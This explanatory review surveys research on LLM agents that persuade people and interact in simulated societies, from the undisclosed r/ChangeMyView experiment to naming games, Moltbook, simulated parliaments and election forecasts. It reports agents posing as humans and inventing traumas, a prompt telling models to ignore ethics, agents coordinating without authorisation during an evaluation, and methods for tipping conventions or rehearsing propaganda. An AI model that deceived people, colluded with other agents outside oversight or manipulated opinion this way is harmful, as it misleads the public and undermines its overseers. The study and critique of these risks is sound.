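The agents also lied about who they were. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released. In 43% of them, the agent claimed a personal identity or experience. One account posed as a male survivor of sexual assault, and another claimed to have been a surrogate mother. Honest human commenters can draw only on experiences they have had, so the comparison with human comments partly measures the advantage of inventing better ones. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't test which features won deltas, so the size of that advantage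 is unknown.

The released comments were spread over 1,515 threads, almost always one per thread, so whatever the true persuasion rate was, it came from single agents and not a crowd. The experiment is better evidence about detection, because the researchers report that no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments.

### The dispute over consent

The rules of r/ChangeMyView forbid undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers told the moderators only after they had finished collecting data. The moderators told the community in April 2025. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologise for breaking the rules but argue that the subject was important enough to justify it, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that a person had checked every comment for harm. The information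 scientist Casey Fiesler called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the effect on the community, since people who suspect they are arguing with bots might stop arguing there.

The defence is harder to accept because the software's instructions to the models included the false claim that the users had given informed consent, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". The moderators also complained that the team had added personalisation without a further ethics review.

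The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal and saw no reason to suppress the findings. Reddit banned the accounts and, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*, prepared legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they permanently stopped using the data. Without a full paper, outsiders can't settle most doubts about the persuasion rate.

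The argument that disclosure would have ruined the study is only partly right. Proma and colleagues told participants they might or might not meet a bot, got their consent and still measured an effect. Velez and colleagues did much the same for eight weeks with a chatbot that people used in ordinary life. A study with consent can't reproduce a community whose members don't know they are taking part, but the researchers could at least have asked the moderators, who say they often help researchers who approach them first. The award experiment also lacked consent and used accounts posing as human, as its authors acknowledge. However, it avoided sensitive topics and didn't invent traumas.

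### Does it last, and does a label help?

*Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) distinguishes compliance, in which people go along with a group without believing it, from conversion, in which their beliefs change. The description game seems to have produced a good deal of compliance. Students in the group with eighteen agents agreed less with their group's final description than students in the group with three, even though they had helped to produce it.

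The best way to tell the two apart is to ask people again in private, some time after the agents have gone. None of these group experiments reports such a follow-up, so it is unknown how long the effect of an artificial crowd lasts. One-to-one persuasion by chatbots fades at least partly within weeks, and compliance could end as soon as the crowd leaves.

There is more evidence on whether telling people they are dealing with AI helps. In the description game, students were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description from a partner they thought was an AI. But they were guessing from the descriptions, so they may have decided a partner was an AI because they disliked the partner's description. This reluctance also seemed to reverse in the group with eighteen agents, though that group had only six people. Only the award experiment assigned the AI label at random,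 and there the label reduced private replies.

Labeling an agent as a bot doesn't remove its influence. The Heidelberg students followed agents that the instructions had identified as bots, and when they later described the others in their group, 90% didn't mention that they were bots. Faces and nicknames may have made the label easy to forget. In Proma and colleagues' experiment, the agent was influential even though 51% of the people who met it later reported that they had interacted with a bot. None of these studies measures how much a label reduces an agent's influence, because none compares a crowd labeled as artificial with an identical crowd that people believe is human.

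Readers who notice that three accounts are labelled as AI may still count them as three separate judgements. Lee and Lee suggest that software should show whether agents share memory, tools or sources, and flag when they reuse the same evidence. Lee and Lee haven't yet tested whether this would lead people to give the crowd less weight.

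## What happens when language-model agents interact with one another?

Three agents that give the same answer may share a source, which Lee and Lee want software to flag, but they may also have persuaded one another. In small games that reward agreement, agents agree quickly, sometimes on an option that no single agent prefers. On Moltbook, a forum where more than 100,000 agents have posted, researchers found hardly any sign that agents influenced one another. What the agents can see and what they are asked to do probably explain more of this difference than group size does.

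### How a shared convention forms

Centola and colleagues had people name a face in pairs. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game with agents, usually 24 at a time and all on the same model. Each encounter has four steps:

1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of ten letters in random order and a record of its last five encounters.
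3. Each picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50. The result goes into both records.

The instructions describe a two-player game and never mention a group, so no agent is told to aim for a letter that everyone will use.

At first the records are empty and few pairs match. Agents nearly always repeat a letter that has just matched and switch letters after a failed match. In a version with two letters, agents running on Llama 3.1 repeated after a match 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. Several letters stay about equally popular for a while. Once one gets ahead, agents who use it match more often and keep using it, and the other letters soon disappear. With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by the 15th round. Groups of 200 agents also agreed,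 at about the same speed, and so did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

### A preference that no single agent has

Flint Ashery and colleagues found that some letters won far more often than others over many runs, even though every letter earns the same points. They studied this most closely with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with an empty record chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference, but M won all 40 group runs. M also won all 40 runs with the older Llama 3, whose agents chose it slightly less than half the time at first.

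The preference for M can hardly come from an agent's first encounter. If agents always repeat a letter that matched and switch after a mismatch, a Q player and an M player who meet will both switch, leaving as many Qs and Ms as before. M can gain a steady advantage only when agents have two or more results to weigh. After two mismatches, Llama 3.1 agents that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third encounter, the overall chance of choosing M was 56%. Other agents then met M more often, matched on it more often and repeated it.

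The strength of this effect depends on the model. Groups of Llama 2 agents chose M in 36 of 40 runs, and groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so in 26 of 40. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, so the Claude groups may have had no preference between these two letters.

A company that checks its agents for bias one at a time would miss this kind of preference. It is harmless when agents choose between the letters Q and M, but it could do harm when the norms concern gender or race. Flint Ashery and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with such norms.

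### How many fixed voices overturn a convention

The researchers then started groups that already agreed on a letter and replaced some members with ones that always played the other letter. The table shows how many replacements it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Group size | Needed to replace Q, the weaker letter | Needed to replace M, the stronger letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
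| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Llama 3.1's figure is zero because its groups abandoned Q without any push. The highest figure, 16 out of 24, is a majority. Claude's 21% is close to the 25% that Centola and colleagues found in people, but the models vary so much that the resemblance may be a coincidence.

The thresholds are approximate. For most models the fixed voices had 30 rounds to succeed, and a smaller number might have succeeded with more time. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs, with a shorter memory. But the difference between the two columns is large for three of the models. Someone trying to change a convention in an agent society would need far fewer accounts to push it the way the group already leans than to push it the other way.

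### Did the agents already know the game?

Language models are trained on a lot of social science, including papers on games like this one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the rules to 14 models and asked whether they recognised them. Most identified a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the agents might be reproducing published findings instead of working out a convention themselves.

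Flint Ashery and colleagues answered the data-leakage criticism in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked several models who they were playing against, and every model described a single partner, although most research on naming games is about whole populations. The researchers also argued that agents following a remembered script would keep using an established letter, whereas a few agents that always gave a different letter could make the tested agents abandon it.

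The reply is persuasive about the group preference and the tipping points, since no textbook could have taught the agents that M beats Q. It is less persuasive about convergence itself, which results largely from the rule "repeat what worked", and agents could easily have learned that rule in training. The rule's origin matters little for predicting what agents will do when they meet, but it matters a lot to researchers who use agents as stand-ins for people. Human subjects have the same problem to some extent. Barrie and Törnberg cite a study in which economics students were more likely than others to play as the theory predicts.

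### What happens to opinions

Early experiments on opinions used models from 2023 and 2024. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2024), Chuang and colleagues gave agents personas and let them exchange views on questions with a known answer, such as whether global warming is real. The groups drifted towards the accurate answer, even though some personas began by denying it. Opinions stayed divided when the researchers told the agents to favour information that fitted their existing beliefs.

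In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld and colleagues simulated political debates between agents playing Republicans and Democrats. The agents drifted towards the model's prior. When the researchers retrained the model to have a different prior, the agents drifted towards that one instead, which is good evidence that the prior caused the drift. Drift towards the prior may also explain the earlier result, because on a question like global warming the model's prior is usually the accurate answer.

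In both experiments the agents talked to whomever the researchers chose. People mostly talk to others who resemble them, a tendency known as homophily. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, placed 100 agents in networks with different levels of homophily. At one extreme, agents had links only to the opposing camp, and at the other only to their own. The agents debated in pairs whether a ship is still the same ship after someone has replaced every part of it. After each exchange, an agent could move one step towards its partner's opinion on a seven-point scale, move one step away, or stay put.

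Agents running on a small Llama model drifted towards agreeing with the statement when the camps mixed. When agents were linked only to the opposing camp, this happened even if just 10 of the 100 had started out agreeing. When the camps were completely separate, a 90% majority against the statement remained the majority. Agents running on a small Gemma model hardly changed their opinions in any of the networks. They began to do so only when the researchers told each agent how opinions were distributed among its neighbours, and then mainly where the camps mixed.

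So whether a drift occurred at all depended on the model, and the network affected how far it could spread. Pressure from the majority can't explain how ten agents won over the other ninety. The Llama agents may have found this answer about the ship more convincing, or they may be inclined to agree with whatever statement they are given. Cau and colleagues used only the positive version of the statement here, so either explanation is possible. They also ran each level of homophily on a single network, so some of the differences between levels could be due to the particular links in each network.

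### A forum of agents

Moltbook, which opened on 27 January 2026, is a Reddit-like site where agents post in topical communities, comment and vote while people watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

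Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, reported about 2.6 million registered agents. Most of those accounts never did anything. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the first eight months, written by only about 185,000 agents. About 124,000 agents were active in the busiest week, during the launch. The number of agents active each week later fell by more than 90%, though the site still received about 10,000 posts a day in early October.

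In some ways this activity resembles human activity. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts attracted enormous discussions while most attracted little, and that activity in a discussion fell roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, much as on Twitter. Voting differed, because a discussion with ten times as many comments got only about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. The researchers ruled out several explanations, such as hidden downvotes, and don't know what causes the difference.

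Patterns like these can arise even if the agents pay no attention to one another. For example, a feed that shows popular posts first will concentrate comments on a few of them. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 93.5% of comments in the first three and a half days got no reply, and that about a third of all messages were exact copies of others. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, which run to 9 March, 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. Comments that contradicted the post made up about 0.01% of the links between comments and posts, which would be remarkably low for a human forum.

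Li and colleagues tested directly whether agents changed one another, using data up to 8 February. They measured how similar posts were in meaning and found no influence in any of these comparisons:

- **Votes:** An agent's next ten posts were no closer to its high-scoring posts than to its low-scoring ones, beyond what randomly shuffled scores would produce.
- **Comments:** After commenting on a post, an agent wrote no more like that post than it had before, compared with a random post from the same day.
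- **The group:** Agents' later posts were no closer to the forum's average than their earlier ones.

No lasting leaders appeared either. The few accounts that received the most attention changed from day to day. The researchers also posted 45 requests for the names of influential users or notable posts. Only fifteen received comments, and only one received recommendations of accounts or posts that existed. Those recommendations didn't agree with one another.

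Less than two weeks is a short time for a society to form, and that period was the chaotic launch. The comment test needed 20 posts before and 20 after each comment, so it must have drawn mainly on very prolific accounts, which may be the least responsive. It is also unclear how much the agents could remember, which matters because an agent that never sees how its old posts scored can't learn from the votes. Li and colleagues list agent-level memory as one of Moltbook's features, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the agents had no persistent memory between sessions.

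The clearest measured influence on the agents was the checklist, a text file from the site's operators. Daily posts fell by half after the platform redesigned the checklist at the start of March. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until the platform made upvoting an explicit step.

### People behind the accounts

Owners also write their agents' instructions, and on Moltbook they could write a post themselves and have an agent's account publish it. The site had no way to check that an agent was acting on its own, or to stop someone from registering accounts in bulk with a script. The security firm Wiz, whose findings De Marzo and colleagues report, traced the 1.5 million accounts registered at the time to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each.

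Individual posts are nearly worthless as evidence. If an agent announces a new religion or a plot against its owner, a reader can't tell whether the model came up with the idea, the owner asked for it, or the owner wrote the post themselves.

The statistics hold up better, but not as well as De Marzo and colleagues suggest. They argue that there was too much activity for people to have controlled each interaction. People surely couldn't have typed it all by hand, but simple scripts can produce any amount of text without a language model making any decisions. Spam flooded fewer than 1% of the posts in their data, but those posts held about 10 million comments, roughly half the total. The researchers removed them, but less obvious automation may remain.

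Scripts also lead studies to understate how much agents influence one another. A program that posts the same advertisement all day doesn't adapt to anybody, so a forum full of such programs would look unsocial even if its real agents were influencing one another. Li and colleagues removed only posts that appeared more than 1,000 times without variation. Shared owners lead studies to overstate it, since 88 agents with similar instructions may resemble one another without ever having interacted.

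### Why the games converged and the forum didn't

In June 2026, AI agents undergoing an evaluation coordinated with one another without authorisation. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses the public record of what the agents wrote to study how wording spreads. For 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "deadline" and "horizon", an agent's chance of using one form was close to that form's share of the page it was writing on. When that page and recent messages elsewhere favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time. As a result, wording became fairly consistent within each page but differed between pages.

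The researchers describe this with a formula for the probability that an agent writes form A when the alternative is B:

P(A) = h_A + (1 − h_A − h_B) × s

Here s is A's share of what the agent sees, and h_A and h_B are the chances that it writes A or B out of habit, whatever it sees. If all agents see everything the others write, A's share stops changing when P(A) equals s, which happens at

s = h_A ÷ (h_A + h_B).

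This has the same form as the voter model's result for a group with fixed voices on both sides. The language model's habits act like a few fixed voices inside every agent. If habit produces A 6% of the time and B 2%, A eventually makes up 75% of the writing, whichever form was more common at first. When the habits are weak, this takes a long time, and in the meantime the form that came first has a large advantage. De Marzo and colleagues found that habits were weakest for terms the agents had coined themselves and strongest for conventions such as capital letters and number formats.

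The formula describes wording and may not apply to opinions, but it suggests how the same agents could drift towards the model prior in a debate, settle on an arbitrary letter in a game and form no consensus on a forum. In the naming game, an agent sees little except the rules and other agents' choices, has at most 26 options and earns points for matching. A Moltbook agent sees its owner's instructions, the checklist and whatever posts the feed shows. It can write about anything and gains nothing by agreeing. Moltbook agents also have different owners, whereas each naming game used identical copies of one model.

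The studies also measured different things. A Moltbook agent might borrow a phrase from the discussion it is replying to and then return to its usual subject. That would count as copying in the study of wording, but Li and colleagues would record no adaptation. Researchers could separate these explanations by removing the points from the naming game, or by showing every agent on a forum the same few posts.

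### Parliaments of agents

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) tested whether the rules of a simulated state change how agents govern it, as their dependence on their surroundings would suggest. The simulation had 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. Over ten legislative sessions, they debated, passed laws and held elections. They faced a 40% budget shortfall in the fourth session and a water shortage in the ninth, amid rumours that a council member was diverting supplies to allies.

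The agents had dramatic personas, and many had hidden agendas. One agent might be the child of political prisoners, and another might lose composure at the words "emergency powers". The researchers varied two main features of the institutions. The constitution was either a minimal set of weakly enforced rules or a charter that told the agents in government to include minorities, state trade-offs openly and put public welfare first. Debate was either free or led by the mediator, which summarised the arguments and proposed compromises.

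The main measure, the Power-Preservation Index, comes from software that scans speeches, bills and media reports for self-serving or undemocratic proposals, such as banning the opposition from a debate or bypassing the legislature. The software weights each proposal by severity, so a higher score is worse.

| | Minimal rules, free debate | Charter, free debate | Charter, mediated debate |
|---|---|---|---|
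| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Polarisation | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Under the minimal rules, a legislator threatened to cut projects in colleagues' districts unless they passed a bill. When the agents faced the same budget crisis with the charter and the mediator, they agreed on a wealth tax with independent audits and an end date.

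Srinivasan and Patapati conclude that good institutions can restrain agents. The differences are large, but the index is weak evidence for this conclusion because the charter adds instructions to the agents' prompts and the index then scores the agents' language. An agent told to respect minorities will propose fewer bans on the opposition simply because it follows instructions. A human constitution has to restrain politicians who would rather ignore it, through courts, elections and rivals with power of their own. The number of policies enacted depends less directly on wording, but enacting more policies isn't always an improvement.

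The comparison also leaves out mediated debate under the minimal rules, so the mediator's effect without the charter is untested. Srinivasan and Patapati used only a few runs for each set-up. Their design includes proportional representation, but all three sets of results come from first-past-the-post elections, so they provide no evidence about which electoral system works better, even among agents. A harder test would be to instruct some legislators to evade the charter and then measure what they managed to do, such as how much money they diverted or how many opponents they kept from voting.

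## How are elections and public debates simulated?

The 17 agents in Srinivasan and Patapati's parliament governed an invented state and did not represent any particular population. Simulating a real election requires agents that resemble a real electorate, and simulating a public debate also requires a realistic model of who sees whose posts. Few projects have both. In most election simulators the agents never interact, so the result is an opinion poll of invented people. Agents in simulated social networks interact constantly but seldom match any country's voters.

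### One voter, one round

Suppose the town is about to hold a referendum on closing the high street to cars, and a researcher wants to simulate it with 1,000 agents. A complete generative social simulation has eight steps:

1. Draw 1,000 residents whose ages, jobs and other traits match the town's statistics.
2. Turn each set of traits into a persona.
3. Give each agent a starting opinion, either from a survey or by asking the model.
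4. Decide which agents follow which.
5. Make some agents active and show each of them a few posts.
6. Ask the model for each active agent's new opinion.
7. Have the agent post, reply, vote or do nothing.
8. After the last round, weight the votes and add them up.

Steps 5 to 7 repeat in every round.

One of the agents is Ruth, a 71-year-old retired nurse who has no car and lives a ten-minute walk from the high street. Before any discussion, the model gives her a 60% chance of voting to close the street, a 25% chance of voting to keep it open and a 15% chance of staying at home. At seven in the evening, when she is usually online, a random draw makes her active. The software picks five posts for her, mostly from people she follows. In the most popular one, a pharmacist writes that some patients can only reach the shop by car. The software then sends the model Ruth's persona, her previous answer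 and the five posts. The model returns new chances of 45%, 40% and 15%, and a short post in which Ruth asks whether disabled drivers would be exempt. Her followers may see that post in the next round.

If people over 65 make up 15% of the agents but 25% of those who usually vote, each of them gets a weight of 25 ÷ 15, or 1.67. Were the simulation to stop here, Ruth would add 0.75 votes for closing the street and 0.67 for keeping it open. The predicted share for closing it is

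Σ w_i c_i ÷ Σ w_i (c_i + o_i),

where w_i is agent i's weight, c_i and o_i are its chances of voting to close the street or keep it open, and Σ means adding up over all the agents.

The researcher can then rerun the evening without the pharmacist's post and see whether Ruth still changes her mind, which nobody can do with a real voter. Models often give different answers to the same input, so a fair comparison takes many reruns.

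Official statistics may give the number of residents over 65 and the number without a car, but not the number over 65 without a car, which makes it hard to draw a representative sample. *ElectionSim* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) fills such gaps with a standard method called iterative proportional fitting. Suppose a survey of 100 residents found 60 younger people with a car and 20 without, and 10 older people with a car and 10 without. The true totals are 70 younger and 30 older, 65 with a car and 35 without. The method multiplies each age group's numbers so that they add up to 70 and 30, then multiplies each car group's numbers so that they add up to 65 and 35. The second step slightly changes the age totals, so the method repeats both steps until the totals settle. In this example, the 100 residents end up including about 16 older people without a car.

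### From a town of 25 to a million accounts

*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) presented Smallville, a simulated town of only 25 inhabitants, none of whom represented a real person. The researchers aimed for believable behaviour, though they already suggested using such populations to try out social systems and theories.

In 2024 Park and colleagues built agents from interviews with about 1,000 real people. *FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these agents closely reproduced the people's survey answers. A persona based on an interview can include details that no census records, such as why someone stopped trusting the council. But someone has to conduct each interview, while software can generate a persona from census data instantly.

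*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates X and Reddit with up to a million agents. An agent can take 21 actions, including following, muting and doing nothing. Each agent has a probability of being active for each hour of the day, and a round represents three minutes. On the simulated X, an agent's feed mixes popular posts from accounts it follows with posts that match its interests from accounts it doesn't follow.

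Yang and colleagues simulated the spread of 198 real Twitter rumours. The simulated spread curves differed from the real ones by about 30%. The simulated rumours reached roughly as many people as the real ones, but through shorter chains of reposts. In a Reddit test, the researchers gave some comments one like or one dislike at the start. Agents responded to the like much as people had in an earlier experiment, but people tended to defend disliked comments, while the agents joined in against them. A simulation with this flaw would exaggerate how easily a few hostile accounts can suppress an opinion. These agents ran on a small model, Llama 3 8B, and newer models may behave differently.

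In their largest run, four true news stories and four false ones spread among a million ordinary agents and 196 popular accounts. On all four topics, more posts resembled the false story than the true one. That doesn't show that the agents believed the false stories, because the software compared words, and a post that debunks a story shares many words with it. The run had 60 rounds, and an ordinary agent had a 1% chance of being active in each. The chance of never being active was therefore 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so more than half of the ordinary agents probably did nothing.

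Even so, those three simulated hours took up to a week on 24 high-end graphics processors. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, a designer has to trade the number of agents against computing power, running time and the accuracy of each agent. One shortcut is to call the model once for a whole type of person, such as an age group, and reuse the answer. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) has since described still larger populations.

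AgentSociety, a platform from 2025, puts fewer agents in a more detailed environment. Its developers simulated the social lives of more than 10,000 agents, who interacted with each other and their environment five million times. They used it to study polarisation and inflammatory messages, as well as a universal basic income and a hurricane, which affect people's lives directly rather than through their feeds. In *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents work, spend, pay tax and receive a basic income while they exchange opinions about society. Their opinions were more polarised when incomes were more unequal, a link that a simulation of conversation alone could not produce.

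### Calling an election that has already happened

ElectionSim simulates an electorate based on Twitter users. Zhang and colleagues collected 171 million posts from 2020 and kept about a million users who had written enough in English. They used classifiers to estimate each user's sex, age, race, ideology and party. The researchers then sampled users to match each state's population and had a language model answer a questionnaire as each of them, with no communication between the agents.

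Qwen2.5 72B, the best-performing model, picked the right winner of the 2020 presidential election in 26 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.) when users were drawn at random. Matching the users to each state raised this to 43, and adding their own posts to the personas raised it to 46. A sample ten times as large, with about 300,000 agents, gave 47 correct results.

The simulation got only one more state right than a forecast that repeated the 2016 winner everywhere, which would have got 46 right because five states changed hands in 2020. The simulation also started with a great deal of information about the vote, because the researchers matched each state's agents on party and ideology. Its estimates of the candidates' shares were typically off by about 7 points, or 4 in the battleground states. In a comparison covering six states, an older simulation that used hand-written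 rules instead of a language model did almost as well, with a typical error of 4.8 points against 4.4.

The models could also have used the actual election result. They were released years later, and their training text certainly included who won. Zhang and colleagues excluded users' posts from November 2020 onwards but couldn't remove the outcome from the model, and they suspect it affected the simulation. GPT-4o-mini did no better when given users' dated posts, perhaps because without them it relied more on what it had learned about the election in training.

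FlockVote avoids the most obvious form of this problem because its language model dates from more than six months before the vote it simulates. Zhou and colleagues simulated the 2024 US presidential election with an April 2024 version of the Chinese model Qwen-Max. They created 1,000 agents in each of seven swing states and gave each agent eight traits, such as age, occupation, education and religion, but no party affiliation. Each agent also received a summary of the candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion, then estimated its chances of voting for Donald Trump, for Kamala Harris, or for neither. Trump won six of the seven simulated states, and Harris won Nevada by 0.17 points.

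Trump won all seven swing states. Zhou and colleagues call the Nevada forecast nearly right because the race was close, but Trump won there by about three points. The six correct forecasts aren't independent successes, since the same model and summary produced all of them, and anything that shifted one towards Trump probably shifted the others too.

The choice of model made a large difference. In Georgia, with the same neutral summary, the April version of Qwen-Max put Trump ahead by 10 points, while the September version put Harris ahead by 16. Four of the six models tested there put Harris ahead. Trump won the state by about two points, so the April version had the right winner but overstated his margin by about eight points. Zhou and colleagues admit that their choice of model was "fortuitous".

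Although the April model's training data can't have included the result, the researchers' choices could still introduce information about the race. They included religion partly because it brought the simulated results closer to polls from September 2024. The summary given to agents also included which voters each position might attract. For example, it described Trump's stance on abortion as one that "may be more appealing to conservatives", which left an agent with a conservative profile little to infer.

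Small changes to the instructions could affect the simulated vote as much as a campaign. Across eight versions of the background information, Harris's support in Pennsylvania ranged from 36% to 59%. One agent, a Protestant woman over 75, preferred whichever of Trump and Harris the answer form listed second, and had a 50% chance of voting for that candidate.

### What a published poll does to the votes

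Voters in a real campaign see polls and may abandon a candidate who can't win. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) adds polling to simulated elections. In its fictional elections, 100 agents choose among seven parties without knowing what the others think, then see the totals and vote again. The agents' incomes, taxes and opinions come from Hashimoto and colleagues' economic simulation.

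The researchers measured how far the votes were concentrated with the effective number of candidates,

1 ÷ (f₁² + f₂² + …),

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the candidates' shares of the vote. Two candidates with half the votes each give exactly 2. Shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give 2.6, because the third candidate counts for less than a full competitor. Political scientists expect this number to fall to about 2 when only one candidate can win, as supporters of the others switch to avoid wasting their votes. Under proportional representation, where smaller parties also win seats, it should fall much less.

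| Model | One winner: before → after the poll | Proportional, five seats: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.89 → 2.45 | 2.99 → 2.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.61 → 1.48 | 4.84 → 2.44 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.22 → 2.27 | 4.40 → 2.20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2.59 → 1.80 | 2.95 → 2.15 |

The poll concentrated the vote in every case, and Onami and colleagues consider the one-winner results consistent with the theory. But Llama's 1.48 is about as lopsided as a race split 80 to 20, which is much more lopsided than abandoning hopeless candidates would explain. For the other three models, the number fell by nearly the same proportion under both systems. Some of the fall under proportional representation may be strategic, because with only five seats a vote for a very small party is still wasted. The rest looks more like the herding that Yang and colleagues found.

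Besides the poll totals, the second set of instructions in the one-winner elections discussed wasted votes, permitted strategic voting and named the leader as the likely winner. An agent that switched its vote may have been following this advice rather than responding to the totals. Showing one group the totals without commentary, and having another group vote twice without seeing them, would separate the two effects.

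Onami and colleagues also simulated past legislative elections in seven countries. With gpt-oss-20b, the most successful of the four models, the simulation identified the largest party in only two countries, Germany and Japan, and ranked the parties fairly well in four. The observed results came from a dataset published in 2023, before any of the models was released, so the models could have seen them in training. The researchers replaced party names with anonymous labels to prevent recall, but a model might still recognise a party from its platform and size. The agents also received the vote shares from the previous election, so a roughly correct ranking may show only that parties' relative sizes change slowly.

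### Does it help to have many sources?

A simulation can help isolate a cause even if it fails as a forecast. In real campaigns, an operator with more accounts usually also reaches more people, so it is hard to tell whether the number of sources matters in itself. Usman and Williamson (2026) separated the number of sources from exposure in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*. Twelve agents with balanced opinions debated questions of platform policy, such as whether to label AI content, for six rounds. After the first round, each agent saw four ordinary posts and one hostile post per round. The hostile posts came either from a single account or from four accounts making the same argument in their own words, with the same total exposure in both cases.

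Four sources had no reliable advantage over one across 448 runs, which also included two comparison conditions. On a scale from −3 to +3, four sources moved opinion 0.06 points further than one when tested on four smaller models, and 0.04 points less when tested on three larger ones. Both differences could be due to chance, and the margins of error make an advantage above about 0.13 points unlikely.

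This seems to conflict with the experiments in which several agents put more pressure on people than one did. But Lee and Lee's participants faced three opponents in the same chat, while these agents saw one hostile post at a time. Whether a message comes from a new stranger may also affect people more than agents. The result suggests that researchers should hold exposure constant before attributing a campaign's success to its number of accounts.

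Usman and Williamson also compared agents that saw a feed of popular posts with agents that saw only the topic. Agents with the feed came to use slightly more similar wording, but did not necessarily hold more similar opinions. Attempts to measure opinions from the text worked poorly. In an earlier trial, two language models judged which side the agents had ended up on, and they agreed in only 44% of cases.

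### When everyone in the group has an AI adviser

In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents may genetically modify their unborn children. Agents playing people rated a statement from 1 to 5, exchanged reasons over several rounds and remembered their last four encounters. In most versions they also consulted an AI adviser instructed to agree, disagree or stay neutral. Some advisers were given the person's answer or a profile with details such as religion, while others had no information about the person.

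The researchers measured how far an adviser moved the final average, in either direction, from the average without one. In mixed groups, a disagreeing adviser moved it by 0.12 points with no information and by 0.21 with a profile. A neutral adviser had little effect in mixed groups (0.07) but more in groups of similar people (0.12), perhaps because nobody else there offered a different view.

The profile result probably overstates what personalisation can do. A simulated person consists of little more than its profile, so the adviser received almost everything there was to know about it. A chatbot knows far less about a real user, and tailoring mattered little in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments on people. The result for similar groups may be partly noise, since those groups had four members and the mixed ones seven, averages from smaller groups vary more, and the measure counts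 every deviation as influence. Grisold and Schneider reasonably present their findings as hypotheses for later studies, but they also suggest that regulators might require chatbots to be neutral, and a simulation with no human participants can't support that.

### What the simulations are for

Some researchers use simulations to explore what might happen or how an outcome could have come about. *ScioMind* (2026) reconstructs how voters might have reasoned about issues in 2024 and states that this is not a validated prediction. These simulations can suggest survey questions, such as whether inflation unsettled people's opinions more than health care did.

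Other researchers try to explain a mechanism by removing one part of a simulation and rerunning it. Onami and colleagues also simulated a parliament that considered 100 fictional bills. Removing party discipline reversed the outcome for 29% of the bills, and removing the districts' interests reversed it for 20%. Removing lobbyists or the bureaucracy reversed 16 or 17%, but much of that might be due to chance, because rerunning the simulation with nothing removed would probably reverse some outcomes too.

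A government or campaign can also use a simulation to test a policy or message before releasing it. *POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) recreated controversies on the Chinese platform Weibo and restarted the simulation several times from the same moment, each time with a different official response. Under some conditions, sympathetic messages made the simulated public mood worse. Real people may not react the same way. The designers had given some agents fixed beliefs, for example that information deserves more investigation the more someone suppresses it, and these beliefs may have caused part of the backlash.

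The same method would let a propagandist rehearse a manipulation campaign. Testing messages on a real platform takes a large audience, and a bad version may expose the accounts behind it. A simulation needs only computing time and has no real users who might complain. To study the threat, *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) extends OASIS by giving malicious agents private channels and a shared memory. A propagandist could use similar software to prepare an attack.

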